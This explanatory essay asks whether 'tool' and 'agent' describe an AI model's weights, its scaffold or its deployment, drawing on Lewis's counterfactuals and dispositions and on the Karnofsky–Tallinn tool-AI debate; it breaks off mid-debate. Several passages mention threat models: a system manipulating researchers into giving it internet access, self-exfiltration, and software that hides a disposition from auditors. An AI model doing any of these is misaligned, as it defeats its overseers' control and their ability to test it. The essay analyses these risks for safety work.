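# What the words "tool" and "agent" describe in an AI system: the weights, the scaffold or the whole deployment

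## Tools, agents and the three things the words could describe

People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) often sort systems into tools and agents. A tool produces information or results for someone else to act on, and does not itself pursue goals. An agent chooses actions for their expected effect on a goal. Suppose a company trains a chat model, a program that takes in text and produces text, and puts it on a website. A visitor types a question, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. The company also sells a second program, which runs on the customer's own computer. This program sends the customer's request to the same chat model, carries out whatever file edits or e-mails the model's reply calls for, feeds the results back to the model and repeats the process until the job is finished. The same unchanged model looks like a tool on the website and like an agent in the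 second program.

The words "tool" and "agent" could describe the trained model, the model together with the software around it, or the whole deployment, including the people who use it and the accounts it can reach. The thing being classified can be called the *bearer* of the type, and most writers don't say which bearer they mean. Ordinary usage doesn't settle the question. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) objects that developers now apply the word "agent" to a great many applications of language models. One of its examples is a study of humanlike trust that used the word for a pipeline of language models with elaborate prompts.

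### Bostrom's four types and Grace's two axes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses four types of advanced AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An *oracle* only answers questions. A *genie* carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A *sovereign* acts autonomously in the world, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives. A *tool* is a system that its designers did not set out to make goal-directed. Holden Karnofsky had defended this type in 2012, with Google Maps as his example.

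These types overlap. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, records in *Superintelligence 15* Bostrom's remark that the line between genies and sovereigns is fine. A genie with a large enough command might work for years before it pauses, and a sovereign might describe each step to its owners before taking it. Bostrom also held that each type could more or less emulate the others. A genie ordered only to answer questions serves as an oracle, and people who can build a good oracle can probably build a generally capable AI of some other type. On his account, the types differ in how people keep control of a powerful machine, not in what it could ultimately do. Because a machine that obeys one person is only as safe as that person, he thought even the types' order of safety was less obvious than it seems.

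Oracles are hard to classify as tools or agents. An oracle only answers questions, but Bostrom allows that it might be either a tool without goals or a rational agent whose builders have confined it to that task. The chat model on the website fits his definition of an oracle well enough, but that doesn't settle whether it is a tool.

Grace suggested that two axes lie behind the four types. *Goal-directedness* is how far an AI acts on a set of preferences, rather than reacting directly to stimuli or following rules regardless of the consequences. *Oversight* is how much ongoing say people have in what it does. A sovereign is highly goal-directed and has little oversight, and Grace points out that this includes quite mundane systems, such as an AI that works in an office without taking over anything. Tools usually have a lot of oversight because a person is using them, but she also describes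 an "autonomous tool", such as a program that continually reads scientific papers and writes accurate popular books without trying to bring about any particular outcome. She concedes that the types fit her axes only roughly, because tools end up in two places and an oracle may be a kind of tool or a kind of tightly constrained genie.

The two axes, oversight and goal-directedness, are useful for the chat model because they apply to different parts of the setup. The customer can reduce oversight by ticking a box that lets the second program send mail without asking first, and this doesn't change the trained model. Goal-directedness is harder to locate, because it might lie in the model, in the loop that keeps calling the model until the job is finished, or in the customer who wrote the request. Grace observes that the two qualities are broadly substitutes, since the more a person directs a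 machine, the less it has to direct itself. If so, a chat model may appear to have no goals on the website because the visitor supplies them.

### Weights, scaffold and deployment

The innermost thing the words could describe is the *weights*, the numbers that training fixes and that determine how the model maps input to output. In the example, the website and the second program use the same weights. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, a model on its own answers one prompt and stops, and it has no memory between calls. It can output a request to use a mail program, but other software has to execute the request.

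That other software belongs to the *scaffold*, which consists of the prompts, memory, tools and control loop around a model. The website has a thin scaffold, perhaps a standing instruction that precedes each visitor's question, some code that stores the conversation and a page that displays it. The second program has a thicker one, with descriptions of the file and mail functions, code that reads the model's replies and calls those functions, and a rule for when to stop. Many writers call all of this a *harness*, and the two words are interchangeable here, although some glossaries separate them. Hugging Face reserves "scaffolding" for what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions, formats) and "harness" for the layer that runs it, but notes that companies often use "harness" for everything except the model. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, uses both words for every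 part of an agent that is fixed and is not weights. The weights and the scaffold together make up the *scaffolded system*.

The widest thing the words could describe is the *deployment*, meaning the scaffolded system together with its permissions, users, operators, institutions and surroundings. For the second program, the deployment includes the customer, the customer's disk and mail account, an employer whose rules put some folders off limits, and the company that can cut off the service.

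A compact notation for these parts comes from Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, who argue that any reported result belongs to a configured system:

S = (M, H, E, U)

M is the model and H is the harness, in which Zhu and Cai include memory, retry logic, credential handling and the controls on the user's screen. E is the operational environment, which supplies the state the system can observe, the actions it can take and the consequences of those actions. U is the user or institution that delegates authority. The weights are the trained part of M, the scaffolded system is the pair (M, H), and the deployment is the whole of S. Between the website and the second program, M stays fixed while H and E change, and U may well be the same person. Zhu and Cai deliberately exclude affected people from U. Someone who receives a badly judged e-mail bears its consequences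 but has delegated nothing, so their scheme places that person outside the system. Even describing the whole deployment therefore requires someone to decide where its boundary lies.

Writers who define "agent" explicitly apply the word to different parts of this scheme. *Context Engineering* (2026) identifies the agent with the software outside the model. The agent persists when a developer swaps one language model for another, because its tools, memory and policies do not depend on which model is running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts a system as an agent only if it runs a loop in which it plans, tries something and adapts to the outcome. Zhu and Cai treat agency as a property of model, harness and environment together, under authority that U has granted. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) denies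 that the language model has agency by itself, because it has no interface with the world, and adds that a human being usually manages that interface. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts even a question-answering model, whose only kind of action is text, as an agent once it interacts with a persistent world.

Much of this disagreement is about what the words refer to. Two of these writers could watch the second program at work, agree on every step it took, and still call different things the agent. The choice begins to affect substantive conclusions when someone asks what a system would do in circumstances it has not yet faced.

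### Affordances and the counterfactual test

Questions of that kind usually concern affordances. The psychologist James Gibson introduced the term for the opportunities an environment offers a creature with particular abilities. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a chair, which affords sitting to an adult and climbing to a toddler. The word has a more practical sense in AI safety work. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, define affordances as the resources and opportunities a system has available for influencing the world, such as internet access. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, keep this definition and give the example of a system that can use mail software but cannot send or receive e-mail until someone connects it to the necessary infrastructure. They also distinguish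 affordances from permissions. A system may have the technical access to read posts on a social media site but lack authorisation to publish there.

Sharkey and colleagues use affordances to distinguish three kinds of capability. A system's *contextual* capabilities are what it could do now, with the affordances it has. Its *reachable* capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it might eventually obtain. They suggest that GPT-4 may fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided, but can find a calculator if it can browse the web. *Absolute* capabilities are what a system could do with any hypothetical set of affordances. A trained model in cold storage has the absolute capability to act as a chatbot, although it can do nothing until someone loads it. Likewise, the chat model on the website has the absolute capability to work through a customer's mail, but not the contextual capability.

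The *counterfactual test* applies the same kind of reasoning to a system's type, classifying the system by what it would do if it had somewhat more affordances than it has. The classification depends on propensity as well as capability, because a system that could pursue a goal through a mail account might have no tendency to do so. Sharkey and colleagues define *propensity* as the tendency to show one behaviour rather than another.

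Such a test is useful because a system may look like a tool only because it lacks the means to act. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) allows for this possibility. He is concerned with systems that use models of the world to select and carry out plans that promote their objectives, but he does not require them to have any particular opportunities for action, so a system that can only answer questions may qualify. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) describes how such a system might work internally. An oracle without access to an environment can still break a goal into parts, ask itself intermediate questions, assess partial results, revise its plan and decide when to stop. The caller receives a response, just as they would from an oracle that does none of this.

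Eliezer Yudkowsky went further in an older argument that Grace reprints. He wrote that a powerful question-answerer needs goals just to decide how to think, and that people overlook this because answering a question does not feel to them like wanting anything. The argument shows that good answers take a lot of directed search, but not that the search has a goal beyond the answer. A system that selects outputs for their accuracy differs from one that selects them for their effect on the reader. An observer often cannot tell the two apart from their answers alone, which is another reason to ask how the system would behave with more room to act.

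There is also a practical motive. A system's access to the world usually changes after someone classifies it, and a type that held only until the next software update would be of little use to a regulator. Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit of every proposal to expand a system's affordances. They also describe a dangerous system whose only outlet is a terminal for communicating with researchers. If it were capable enough, it might manipulate them into giving it internet access.

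The test needs some limit on "somewhat more", or nearly any program would pass as an agent after enough rewiring, and different measures of nearness set that limit in different places. But before choosing a measure, we have to decide what the test applies to. *Towards a logic of affordances* (2025) makes the actor explicit by treating an affordance as a relation φ ⊆ A × O × E among actors, objects and environments, where φ(a, o, e) means that object o affords a certain action to actor a in environment e. Until we specify a, it is unclear which things are available to the actor and which are parts of it.

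Scaffolds straddle the line between an AI system and the affordances available to it. Sharkey and colleagues count scaffolding prompts as part of the system, so a new prompt can change the system's absolute capabilities. They treat scaffolding programs, which pass the outputs of one model to another, as influences on the affordances available to the systems inside. That convention is workable for auditors, but someone who takes the scaffolded system as the bearer would count both prompts and programs as parts of it.

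Someone might ask whether the chat model on the website would act as an agent if it had access to e-mail. If "agent" describes the weights, the second program's loop, file functions and mail account are all additional affordances, and the company has in effect already run the test. With these additions, the weights drive a system that edits files and sends mail in pursuit of a customer's request. One can still dispute how much the weights contribute to that pursuit, but their quiet behaviour on the website is now only weak evidence that they would not act as an agent.

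If "tool" and "agent" describe the website's scaffolded system, that system cannot gain the second program's loop, because the loop would replace its scaffold and produce a different system. It could gain something smaller, such as a function that mails each answer to the visitor, but it would then presumably mail its answers and stop, much as a tool would.

If "tool" and "agent" describe the whole deployment, then what they describe already includes the visitor and the visitor's mail account. The visitor can paste an answer into a message and send it for some purpose, so the deployment already acts on goals through e-mail, though the goals are the visitor's. More access would then have to mean something else, perhaps new authority from an employer. The question about e-mail has no single answer until the person asking it says whether "the chat model" refers to the weights, the scaffold or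 the whole deployment.

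## How a what-if test depends on what is held fixed

Philosophers call a sentence such as "if the chat model had access to e-mail, it would act as an agent" a *counterfactual conditional*, because it describes a situation that isn't actual. Robert Stalnaker published the best-known account of such sentences in 1968, and David Lewis developed his own version in *Counterfactuals* (1973). Both used possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have gone. On their account, a counterfactual is true if, among the worlds where its first half holds, its second half holds in those most similar to the actual world. Suppose a woman is holding a dry match. In some possible worlds she strikes it and it is soaking wet, but those worlds differ from the actual one more than they need to. In the most similar worlds where she strikes it, the match is dry, the air is ordinary and the match lights,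 so it is true that the match would light if she struck it.

In Lewis's version, A is the first half of the conditional, C is the second, and w is the world in which someone assesses it:

The statement "if A were true, C would be true", written A □→ C, is true at a world w if and only if A is true in no possible world, or some world where A and C are both true is more similar to w than any world where A is true and C is false.

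Adding a condition to a what-if test can therefore reverse its result. A match would light if struck, but not if it were wet when struck. Both statements are true because the second describes a situation further from the actual one, in which the match is dry. Two claims about the website's chat model may likewise seem to conflict but both be true. The model might only mail its answers if it were given a mail function, but work through an inbox if it were also given a control loop.

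The account leaves open which similarities matter most. A company that connected its chat model to e-mail would probably have trained the model to use mail software first, so someone who reasons back from the connection to its likely causes will imagine a model with different weights. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), Lewis notes that such backtracking is sometimes inappropriate, and that one can instead hold fixed the actual course of events up to the change. For the counterfactual test, this means keeping today's weights and adding the mail account without assuming the extra training.

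### Finks, masks and Lewis's repair

A *disposition* is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Glass, for example, is fragile even before it breaks. If a system's type depends on what the system would do with more access, the type is a disposition too. The obvious definition is the *simple conditional analysis*, on which an object is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way when exposed to the stimulus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among the philosophers who endorsed this analysis.

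Lewis thought that C. B. Martin had refuted the analysis with an imaginary device, the electro-fink. The device is attached to a dead wire and makes the wire live as soon as a conductor touches it. The conditional is true because the wire would carry current if a conductor touched it, but the disposition is absent because the wire is dead now. In reverse, the device is attached to a live wire and cuts the current when a conductor touches it, so the disposition is present and the conditional is false. Lewis points out that this second device could be as ordinary as a fast circuit-breaker. Philosophers call a disposition *finkish* if the stimulus that should reveal it would remove it.

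Software designers can easily do the same thing. For example, the company's website might switch to a more cautious model whenever a visitor connects a mail account. An auditor who tests the system by connecting an account will then learn only about the cautious model, not the one that was answering questions before.

*Masks* cause a different problem. A fink removes the disposition, whereas a mask leaves it in place and blocks its effect. For example, packing material around a glass stops it from breaking when someone drops the box, but the glass is as fragile as ever. Similarly, an employee who reads every outgoing message and deletes the harmful ones masks whatever tendency the program has to send them.

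Lewis's repair begins with a sorcerer who is fond of one fragile glass from a production line. He does nothing to it, but if anyone strikes it he will instantly cast a spell that makes it unbreakable. The glass would therefore not break if struck, yet it is an exact duplicate of the other glasses from the line, which are fragile. Lewis concludes that it is fragile too, because he holds that a thing's dispositions depend on the laws of nature and its *intrinsic* properties, those it shares with any perfect duplicate whatever the surroundings. He then proposes that x is disposed to give r in response to s if and only if x has some intrinsic property B such that, if x underwent s and kept B for long enough, s and x's having B would together be an "x-complete" cause of r. For the glass, B is presumably something about its molecular structure. The sorcerer's spell would remove B, so under this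 definition the glass's fragility depends on what would happen if it were struck and kept B.

An "x-complete" cause must include every relevant intrinsic property of x, but it may leave out events outside x. Lewis added this requirement to handle the case of a glass that has only some of the properties needed for fragility and would gain the rest when struck. The glass would break, partly because of the properties it already had, but Lewis thinks it would be wrong to call it fragile before it was struck.

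Because of this requirement, the result of the counterfactual test depends on which bearer is chosen. Let x be the chat model's weights, and let the stimulus be the arrival of a control loop and a mail account. The loop lies outside the weights, so a cause can be complete with respect to the weights without including any earlier property of the loop. If the weights contain whatever it takes to choose actions for their effects, they already have the disposition to act as an agent. Now let x be the website's whole scaffolded system. A control loop would be an intrinsic part of that system, but the system doesn't have one. Like the half-fragile glass, it would acquire the missing property only when the test began. Lewis's definition therefore gives different answers for the weights and the scaffolded system, even though the hardware, the software and the imagined change are the same.

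Lewis also considered a simpler repair, holding all the intrinsic properties fixed, but rejected it because a struck glass whose intrinsic properties did not change at all could not bend, vibrate or crack. Similarly, a scaffolded system frozen in every respect could not store a new message in its memory. The person applying the test has to hold fixed whatever underlies the behaviour and let the rest vary, which requires at least a guess about what underlies it.

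The revised definition handles masks less well. A packed glass keeps its molecular structure when someone strikes it and still does not break, so the definition appears to imply that it was never fragile. Lewis's reply was that the stimulus must be specified correctly. A poison, for example, is a substance that causes death when someone ingests it without its antidote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a tension in this reply, because if the packed glass isn't disposed to break when struck but an unpacked duplicate is, then duplicates differ in their dispositions after all. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen accept this result and defend the simple analysis on that basis, saying that the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without its packing. Markus Schlosser reformulates Lewis's definition in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* (2018).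 *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (2021) concludes that no conditional account yet handles all the counterexamples satisfactorily.

For an AI system, the dispute affects how an auditor describes safeguards. The auditor can say that the program has a tendency to send harmful mail, which the employee reviewing its messages masks, or that it has a tendency to send harmful mail when nobody reviews its messages. Both descriptions lead to the same predictions, provided the second includes the condition about review. Without that condition, "This program does not send harmful mail" is accurate while the employee is reviewing messages but misleading as a description of the program alone.

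### Keys, light bulbs and borrowed powers

Lewis's definition works only if dispositions are intrinsic to the things that have them. He supported this with the case of Willie, a weakling and a pacifist whose very large brother is neither. Anyone who picks on Willie will get hurt, but Lewis did not want to credit Willie with a disposition to hurt people, since the relevant property belongs to his brother.

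Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions are extrinsic. Her best-known example is a key that has the power to open a certain door. If someone replaces the lock, the key loses that power, although the key itself has not changed. One response in Lewis's spirit is that the key keeps an intrinsic power to open locks of a certain shape, while the power to open this door belongs to the key and the lock together. Lewis allowed that a two-part system can be disposed to respond when its parts come together. Seungbae Park (2017) rejects extrinsic dispositions and disputes both McKitrick's definition and her six examples.

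On McKitrick's view, a writer could also call the weights themselves, rather than some larger system, an agent in the second program and a tool on the website, just as the key can open one door today and none tomorrow. This fits ordinary speech well. The disadvantage is that the classification can change when the weights are moved. If a laboratory finds that a model is a tool in its own test environment, a customer who installs the same model elsewhere learns very little from this.

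Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, instead attribute intelligence to an agent together with its context. They define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that it belongs to this larger system because performance generally does not survive a change of context. They illustrate this with a battery, a copper wire and a bulb socket, which, when connected properly, will light any bulb that someone screws in. None of the three parts, alone or in pairs, is disposed to light bulbs, so they attribute the disposition to the whole. For this attribution, they also require that something, such as a short circuit, could interfere with the whole, and that the whole works when nothing interferes.

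The procedure depends on an earlier decision about the bulb, which Barack and Jaegle count as part of the stimulus, not of the system. If they had counted the wire and the socket as part of the stimulus too, the battery alone would have passed, since a battery lights a bulb when someone wires it to one. The second program's loop requires the same decision, because it can count either as a part of the system or as a condition.

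Philosophers who write about human abilities distinguish general from specific abilities, which covers part of this. A tennis champion without a racket has the *general* ability to play tennis but lacks the *specific* ability to play now. Much like the champion, the chat model on the website has the general ability to handle a customer's mail but lacks the specific ability because it has no access to the mail.

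A person who has never touched a violin lacks the general ability to play one, but can learn. Barbara Vetter, in her book *Potentiality* (2015), calls a potential to acquire a further potential an *iterated potentiality*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds more broadly that "x can break" expresses a disposition better than "x would break if struck", so the stimulus plays no part in identifying it. Iterated potentiality applies readily to language models. A chat model that cannot run a control loop may still be able to write the code for one, which a visitor could copy and run. Vetter uses chains of potentials to explain possibility in general, and for that purpose they can be any length. A test of type has to limit their length, because sand also has a potential, many steps removed, to become part of a computer that runs an agent.

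### Five changes, three bearers

The table sorts changes that developers commonly make by whether they alter a thing's circumstances or replace the thing itself. This sorting is an inference from the definitions of the weights, the scaffolded system and the deployment, and does not come from any of the works discussed. "Circumstances" means that the thing being tested stays the same, so the test can proceed. "Object" means that the change alters the thing itself, so the result may be a fact about something new.

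| Change | Weights | Scaffolded system | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Circumstances | Object | Object |
| Control loop added | Circumstances | Object | Object |
| Internet access granted | Circumstances | Circumstances, if the software for it is already there | Object |
| Human approver removed | Circumstances | Circumstances, if the approver is a person and not a step in the code | Object |
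| Fine-tuning | Object | Object | Object |

A *system prompt* (a standing instruction like the website's) is one more input to the weights, but it is a component of the scaffolded system and can be an important one. Sharkey and colleagues describe a model with no ability to mount cyberattacks whose system prompt includes the documentation for attack software. The model may pick up the skill from the documentation, so the system can do something that the weights could not do unaided. A control loop is also part of the scaffold and not of the weights.

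The next two rows depend on how the system is built. If the scaffold contains a browsing function and an administrator has blocked the connection, unblocking it changes only the surroundings. If someone has to write the browsing function, the scaffold changes as well. A human approver belongs to the deployment, but many products ask for approval through a line of code, and deleting that line changes the scaffold. Sharkey and colleagues say that requiring a system to ask a person before it spends money or runs code limits its affordances, which agrees with the table's treatment of a human approver.

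*Fine-tuning* means further training of a finished model, usually on much less data. It normally changes the weights, and therefore every bearer that contains them. Some cases are borderline, because some methods add new parameters beside the old ones and some models draw on a *retrieval database*, a store of text that the system searches while composing an answer. Sharkey and colleagues count this database as part of the model in one published design and as part of the surrounding system in another, because the two designs feed the text to the model in different ways.

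If we ignore the conditions in the cells, four of the five changes are circumstances for the weights, two for the scaffolded system and none for the deployment. Another list would give different numbers, but the test could never vary more changes for a wider bearer than for a narrower one, because the bearers are nested and any change to a narrower one also changes the wider ones. The circumstances left to vary for a deployment are mostly events from outside it, such as a stranger's e-mail or a power cut.

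This gives the choice of bearer some strategic value. A developer who wants to keep the label "tool" can define the system broadly and treat each grant of access as creating a new system, which leaves the old classification untouched. A critic can choose the weights as the bearer and count almost anything as a change of circumstances. Lewis's point about holding too much fixed limits the developer's move, because changing an object does not necessarily change the property that underlies its type. Fine-tuning a model to answer in Welsh presumably leaves most of its planning ability intact, so earlier evidence about that ability still has some value. A developer who says the old tests no longer apply should be able to explain how the change affected the property they measured.

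### Two limits of the narrow bearer

Holding only the weights fixed leaves the most to vary in the test, which makes the weights an attractive candidate for what "tool" and "agent" describe, but weights alone do nothing. A language model's core calculation takes a list of *tokens* (words or pieces of words in numerical form) and produces a score for each possible next token. Other software has to turn text into tokens, use the scores to choose the next token, and put the results together. Anyone who asks what the weights would do is therefore assuming some minimal scaffold, even if they don't mention it.

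The choice of that scaffold can change the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a distinction from the study of language and the mind between *competence*, an underlying capacity, and *performance*, the way that capacity shows itself on one occasion under particular constraints. A child may fail a false-belief test, which checks whether she understands that other people can be mistaken, because she misunderstands the question. Likewise, a language model not trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer in the format a test requires. An examiner who reads only its text will then record a failure, even though the model may show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to alternative endings of a sentence.

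One way round the problem is to look inside the model. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that researchers have no rigorous conception of a capability, and considers several. On one of them, a model can add if it contains any circuit that performs addition, whether or not the circuit is ever active. This is close to Lewis's intrinsic property B. It would remove much of the need for a default scaffold if researchers could reliably find such circuits, but in 2023 Sharkey and colleagues judged the methods for doing so inadequate for confident claims about behaviour outside a test. Another conception is more practical. It attributes a capability to a model over a stated domain:

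f|_A ≈ g

Here f is the model, g is a function that carries out the desired task, and A is the set of inputs on which the two approximately agree. The statement is incomplete without A. Someone who calls a set of weights a tool or an agent could likewise name the scaffold they are assuming. Three possible defaults are the plainest software that produces text, the scaffold the developer sells, and the best scaffold anybody has built. The first will make more models look like tools, and the last will make results depend heavily on the skill of outside engineers. The developer's own scaffold is probably the most useful default for a product already on sale, though it is a poor guide to weights that other people can download.

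The second limit concerns weights placed inside a larger machine. For example, an engineer might install an image classifier, a program that labels pictures "cup" or "no cup", in a robot whose planning software finds cups and carries them to the kitchen. If the classifier is the bearer and the robot's body and planner are additional affordances, the classifier appears to pass the counterfactual test for agency, because with those affordances something containing it would pursue cups. It appears to pass even though it labels pictures exactly as it did before it was installed.

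Two cases in *Finkish Dispositions* help to show what has gone wrong. In one, striking a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound, which brings a man who hates styrofoam to tear the dish apart. Few people would call the dish fragile, because fragile things break through a more direct process. In the other, HIV kills indirectly, by weakening the body's defences against other infections, and everyone still calls it a lethal virus. Only some dispositional words, then, require the effect to come about in a standard way. If "agent" works like "fragile", the choice of actions has to take place in the bearer itself, and the classifier is not an agent. If it works like "lethal", any component that reliably leads to goal-directed behaviour qualifies. The second reading might suit someone listing the causes of possible harm, but it is a poor basis for sorting systems into tools and agents, because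 the classifier, the camera and the battery would all be agents.

To use the stricter reading, an observer has to separate a component's contribution from the contributions of the parts around it. Taking the component out is not enough, since a robot without its classifier stops fetching cups, and so does a robot without its battery. Supplying the other parts' work by hand is more informative. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) does something similar for models that process both images and text. It divides a task into steps and measures how well a model performs a step X when the experimenters control the earlier steps that X depends on, written Pa(X):

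Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A_Pa(X) = a))

X = 1 means that the model gets the step right, and "do" means that the experimenters set the condition themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. With a = ∅ they supply nothing, which measures the model's *natural* capability. With a = 1 they supply correct results for the earlier steps, which measures its *intrinsic* capability. With a = 0 they supply false results for those steps, which measures its *resilience*. A model may have a low natural score and a high intrinsic one because it gets the earlier steps wrong.

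The same idea applies to the robot. If a person types in the correct labels and the robot still plans a route and fetches the cup, the planning doesn't come from the classifier. Another check is to change what the actions achieve, for example by making the robot's gripper break every cup it lifts. A planner that chooses actions for their effects should change its plan once it has this information, while the classifier will go on labelling cups as cups. A causal definition of agency makes this kind of check a formal criterion. The chat model in the second program would probably do better than the classifier. If it is told that every message to a certain address bounces, it may well suggest a telephone call. That would be evidence that some of the choosing happens in the weights, although a model that only predicted what a sensible assistant would write might make the same suggestion.

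### Measuring how near a change is

Even after settling whether the word describes the weights, the scaffold or the whole deployment, someone has to decide how much extra access counts as "somewhat more". The theory of similar worlds offers limited help, because people judge similarity differently for different purposes. At least five measures exist, and they rank the same changes in different orders.

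The *size of the edit* is the easiest to record. Replacing a system prompt changes a few lines of text, whereas fine-tuning can change billions of numbers. But size is a poor guide to effect. Deleting one approval step may matter more than rewriting the page that displays the answers. Sharkey and colleagues cite a fine-tuning method that drastically improved a language model's performance with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the computation its original training used. They recommend basing audits on the capability a round of training might add, regardless of the number of updates.

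*Cost* is a better guide to what people will actually do, and outsiders can sometimes estimate computing cost, which is partly why European regulators have used it as a threshold for modified models. But costs fall, so a change that only a large company can afford this year may later be within a student's budget. The system would then move from tool to agent even though nobody had changed it, so a measure of nearness based on cost needs a date.

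*Probability* is the natural measure for someone planning for accidents, because it gives little weight to changes that are easy to make but unlikely. It also allows for degrees. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman define a disposition by the proportion of relevant cases in which the object would respond, so one glass is more fragile than another if it would break in more of them. Similarly, one model could be more disposed than another to act as an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the difficulty that there are infinitely many cases, with no obvious way to weight them or to compare the sizes of infinite sets. AI systems also present a practical difficulty, because the probability of a change depends on other people's plans. A company's promise never to connect its model to e-mail would make the model more of a tool as long as people believed it.

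A related measure is who must make the change. Some changes need only a user who ticks a box, others need an operator or the original developer, and a few require theft. This measure distinguishes cases that match in size and cost. Fine-tuning a model is near for everyone if its developer has published the weights, and remote for outsiders if the developer keeps them secret, although the edit is identical. The measure also assigns responsibility, since it identifies the person whose decision would change the system. It suits the deployment and the scaffolded system better than the weights, which have no users or operators until someone specifies how they will be used.

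The last measure is whether *the system could obtain the affordance itself*. This is the idea behind the reachable capabilities in the framework that Sharkey and colleagues published in November 2023. Their three kinds of capability fit inside one another, from what a system could do now to what it could do with any affordances at all:

contextual ⊆ reachable ⊆ absolute

A new affordance enlarges a system's contextual and reachable capabilities without changing its absolute capabilities. Training on a fixed body of text can increase a model's absolute capabilities while its contextual capabilities remain small, because during training the model can only output predictions about the text in front of it. Sharkey and colleagues expect highly capable systems to be more likely to copy themselves out of a developer's control and more attractive to thieves, so at high levels of capability, systems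 with greater absolute capabilities may also tend to gain more affordances.

Reachability limits Vetter's chains, because each link has to start from something the system can already do. It is the right measure for a system that might persuade someone to let it out of a laboratory, where the change needs no edit, costs nothing and is not intended by any outsider. It is less useful for the chat model on the website. That model may be unable to give itself a control loop, but any programmer who can call it could write one in an afternoon. The model is therefore far from being an agent if judged by what it can reach unaided, but very near if judged by the size and cost of the change and who must make it.

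Reachability also concerns what a system could do, while its type depends on what it would do. Sharkey and colleagues observe that a propensity takes more evidence to establish than a capability. Eliciting a behaviour once, in any setting, shows that the system is capable of it. To establish a propensity, an evaluator has to examine either all of the many possible settings or a representative sample. An evaluator who gives the chat model a mail account and watches it answer one message politely has tested a single nearby case. The measure of nearness determines which other cases belong in the sample, and the choice of bearer determines whether they are still cases of the same system.

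## Google Maps and the debate over tool AI

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was trying to decide whether the Singularity Institute did useful work. The Institute's researchers worried that machines far more capable than people might pursue their goals at everyone else's expense. Karnofsky argued about his doubts with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who shared that worry, for about six weeks by telephone and e-mail. Karnofsky and Tallinn's *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011) records the exchange. Karnofsky asked why such a machine would have to act at all. If it could calculate what the world would look like after various actions, its programmers could have it only report the results.

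Karnofsky modeled his idea of tool AI on Google Maps. The user names a destination, the program displays a route, and the user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Google Maps doesn't drive the car unless someone connects the car to it, a step he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

The following year Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made this one of his main objections to the Institute. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and conceded that the complaints, including the one about tools, were either correct or ones that the Institute had not answered in clear writing. Another writer reposted the passage on tools for discussion as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. The passage is unusual in specifying what the word "tool" describes. By Google Maps, Karnofsky means "the complete software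 package including the display of the map itself", which is the scaffolded system, including the screen but not the driver. He grants that an observer could fit a *utility function*, a rule that scores outcomes, to the package's behaviour, as to any behaviour, but he sees no reason for the package to trick the user, because no single quantity drives its operation.

### Karnofsky's program, line by line

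Karnofsky sent Tallinn a sketch of the code he had in mind for a Google Maps with general intelligence. With shorter names, it looks like this:

```
1  U = scoring rule built from the user's request
2  for each possible action a:
3      outcome = predict(a, D)
4      score = U(outcome)
5      if score is the highest so far, remember a
6  report(the remembered action)
```

Line 1 works out what the user wants and turns it into a scoring rule. Line 2 goes through a fixed list of actions. Line 3 predicts what each action would lead to, using D, a fixed body of data too large for any person to process. Lines 4 and 5 score the prediction and keep the best action found so far. Line 6 opens a display, like the route map, that breaks the action into parts and shows what would probably happen at different times and under different assumptions. Karnofsky thought only line 3 had to do anything that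 people and computers couldn't do at the time. He pictured it using the human method of prediction on better hardware.

Lines 1 to 5 amount to a single formula, in which A is the list of actions and b is the best of them:

b = the action a in A that maximises U(predict(a, D))

Karnofsky's *Objection 2* defines a tool and an agent as systems that make the same calculation but differ in the last step, where a tool reports the action it has calculated and an agent carries it out. His example of a program that can do either is Watson, IBM's quiz player, which spoke its answers on the television show *Jeopardy!* but could equally well have displayed its top candidates and their scores.

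A programmer can turn the sketch into an agent by replacing "report" with "execute" in line 6. Karnofsky relied on the reverse edit. He argued that programmers can choose the reporting version because most modern software lets them separate the calculation from the action. But if the executing step is easy to leave out, it is also easy to add. Most of the difficulty is in providing whatever "execute" has to call. A program that recommends e-mails needs only a mail function, which already exists, whereas a route planner needs a self-driving car.

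The first five lines are the same in both programs. If Lewis was right that perfect duplicates have the same dispositions, those five lines cannot be a tool in one program and an agent in the other. Karnofsky's distinction must therefore apply to something that includes line 6, such as the complete package.

### Tallinn's main loop

In an e-mail three days after the telephone call, Tallinn objected that a reporting program would be unstable because someone could connect it to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal. His example was a master program that repeatedly queries the reporting program about which packets of data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere.

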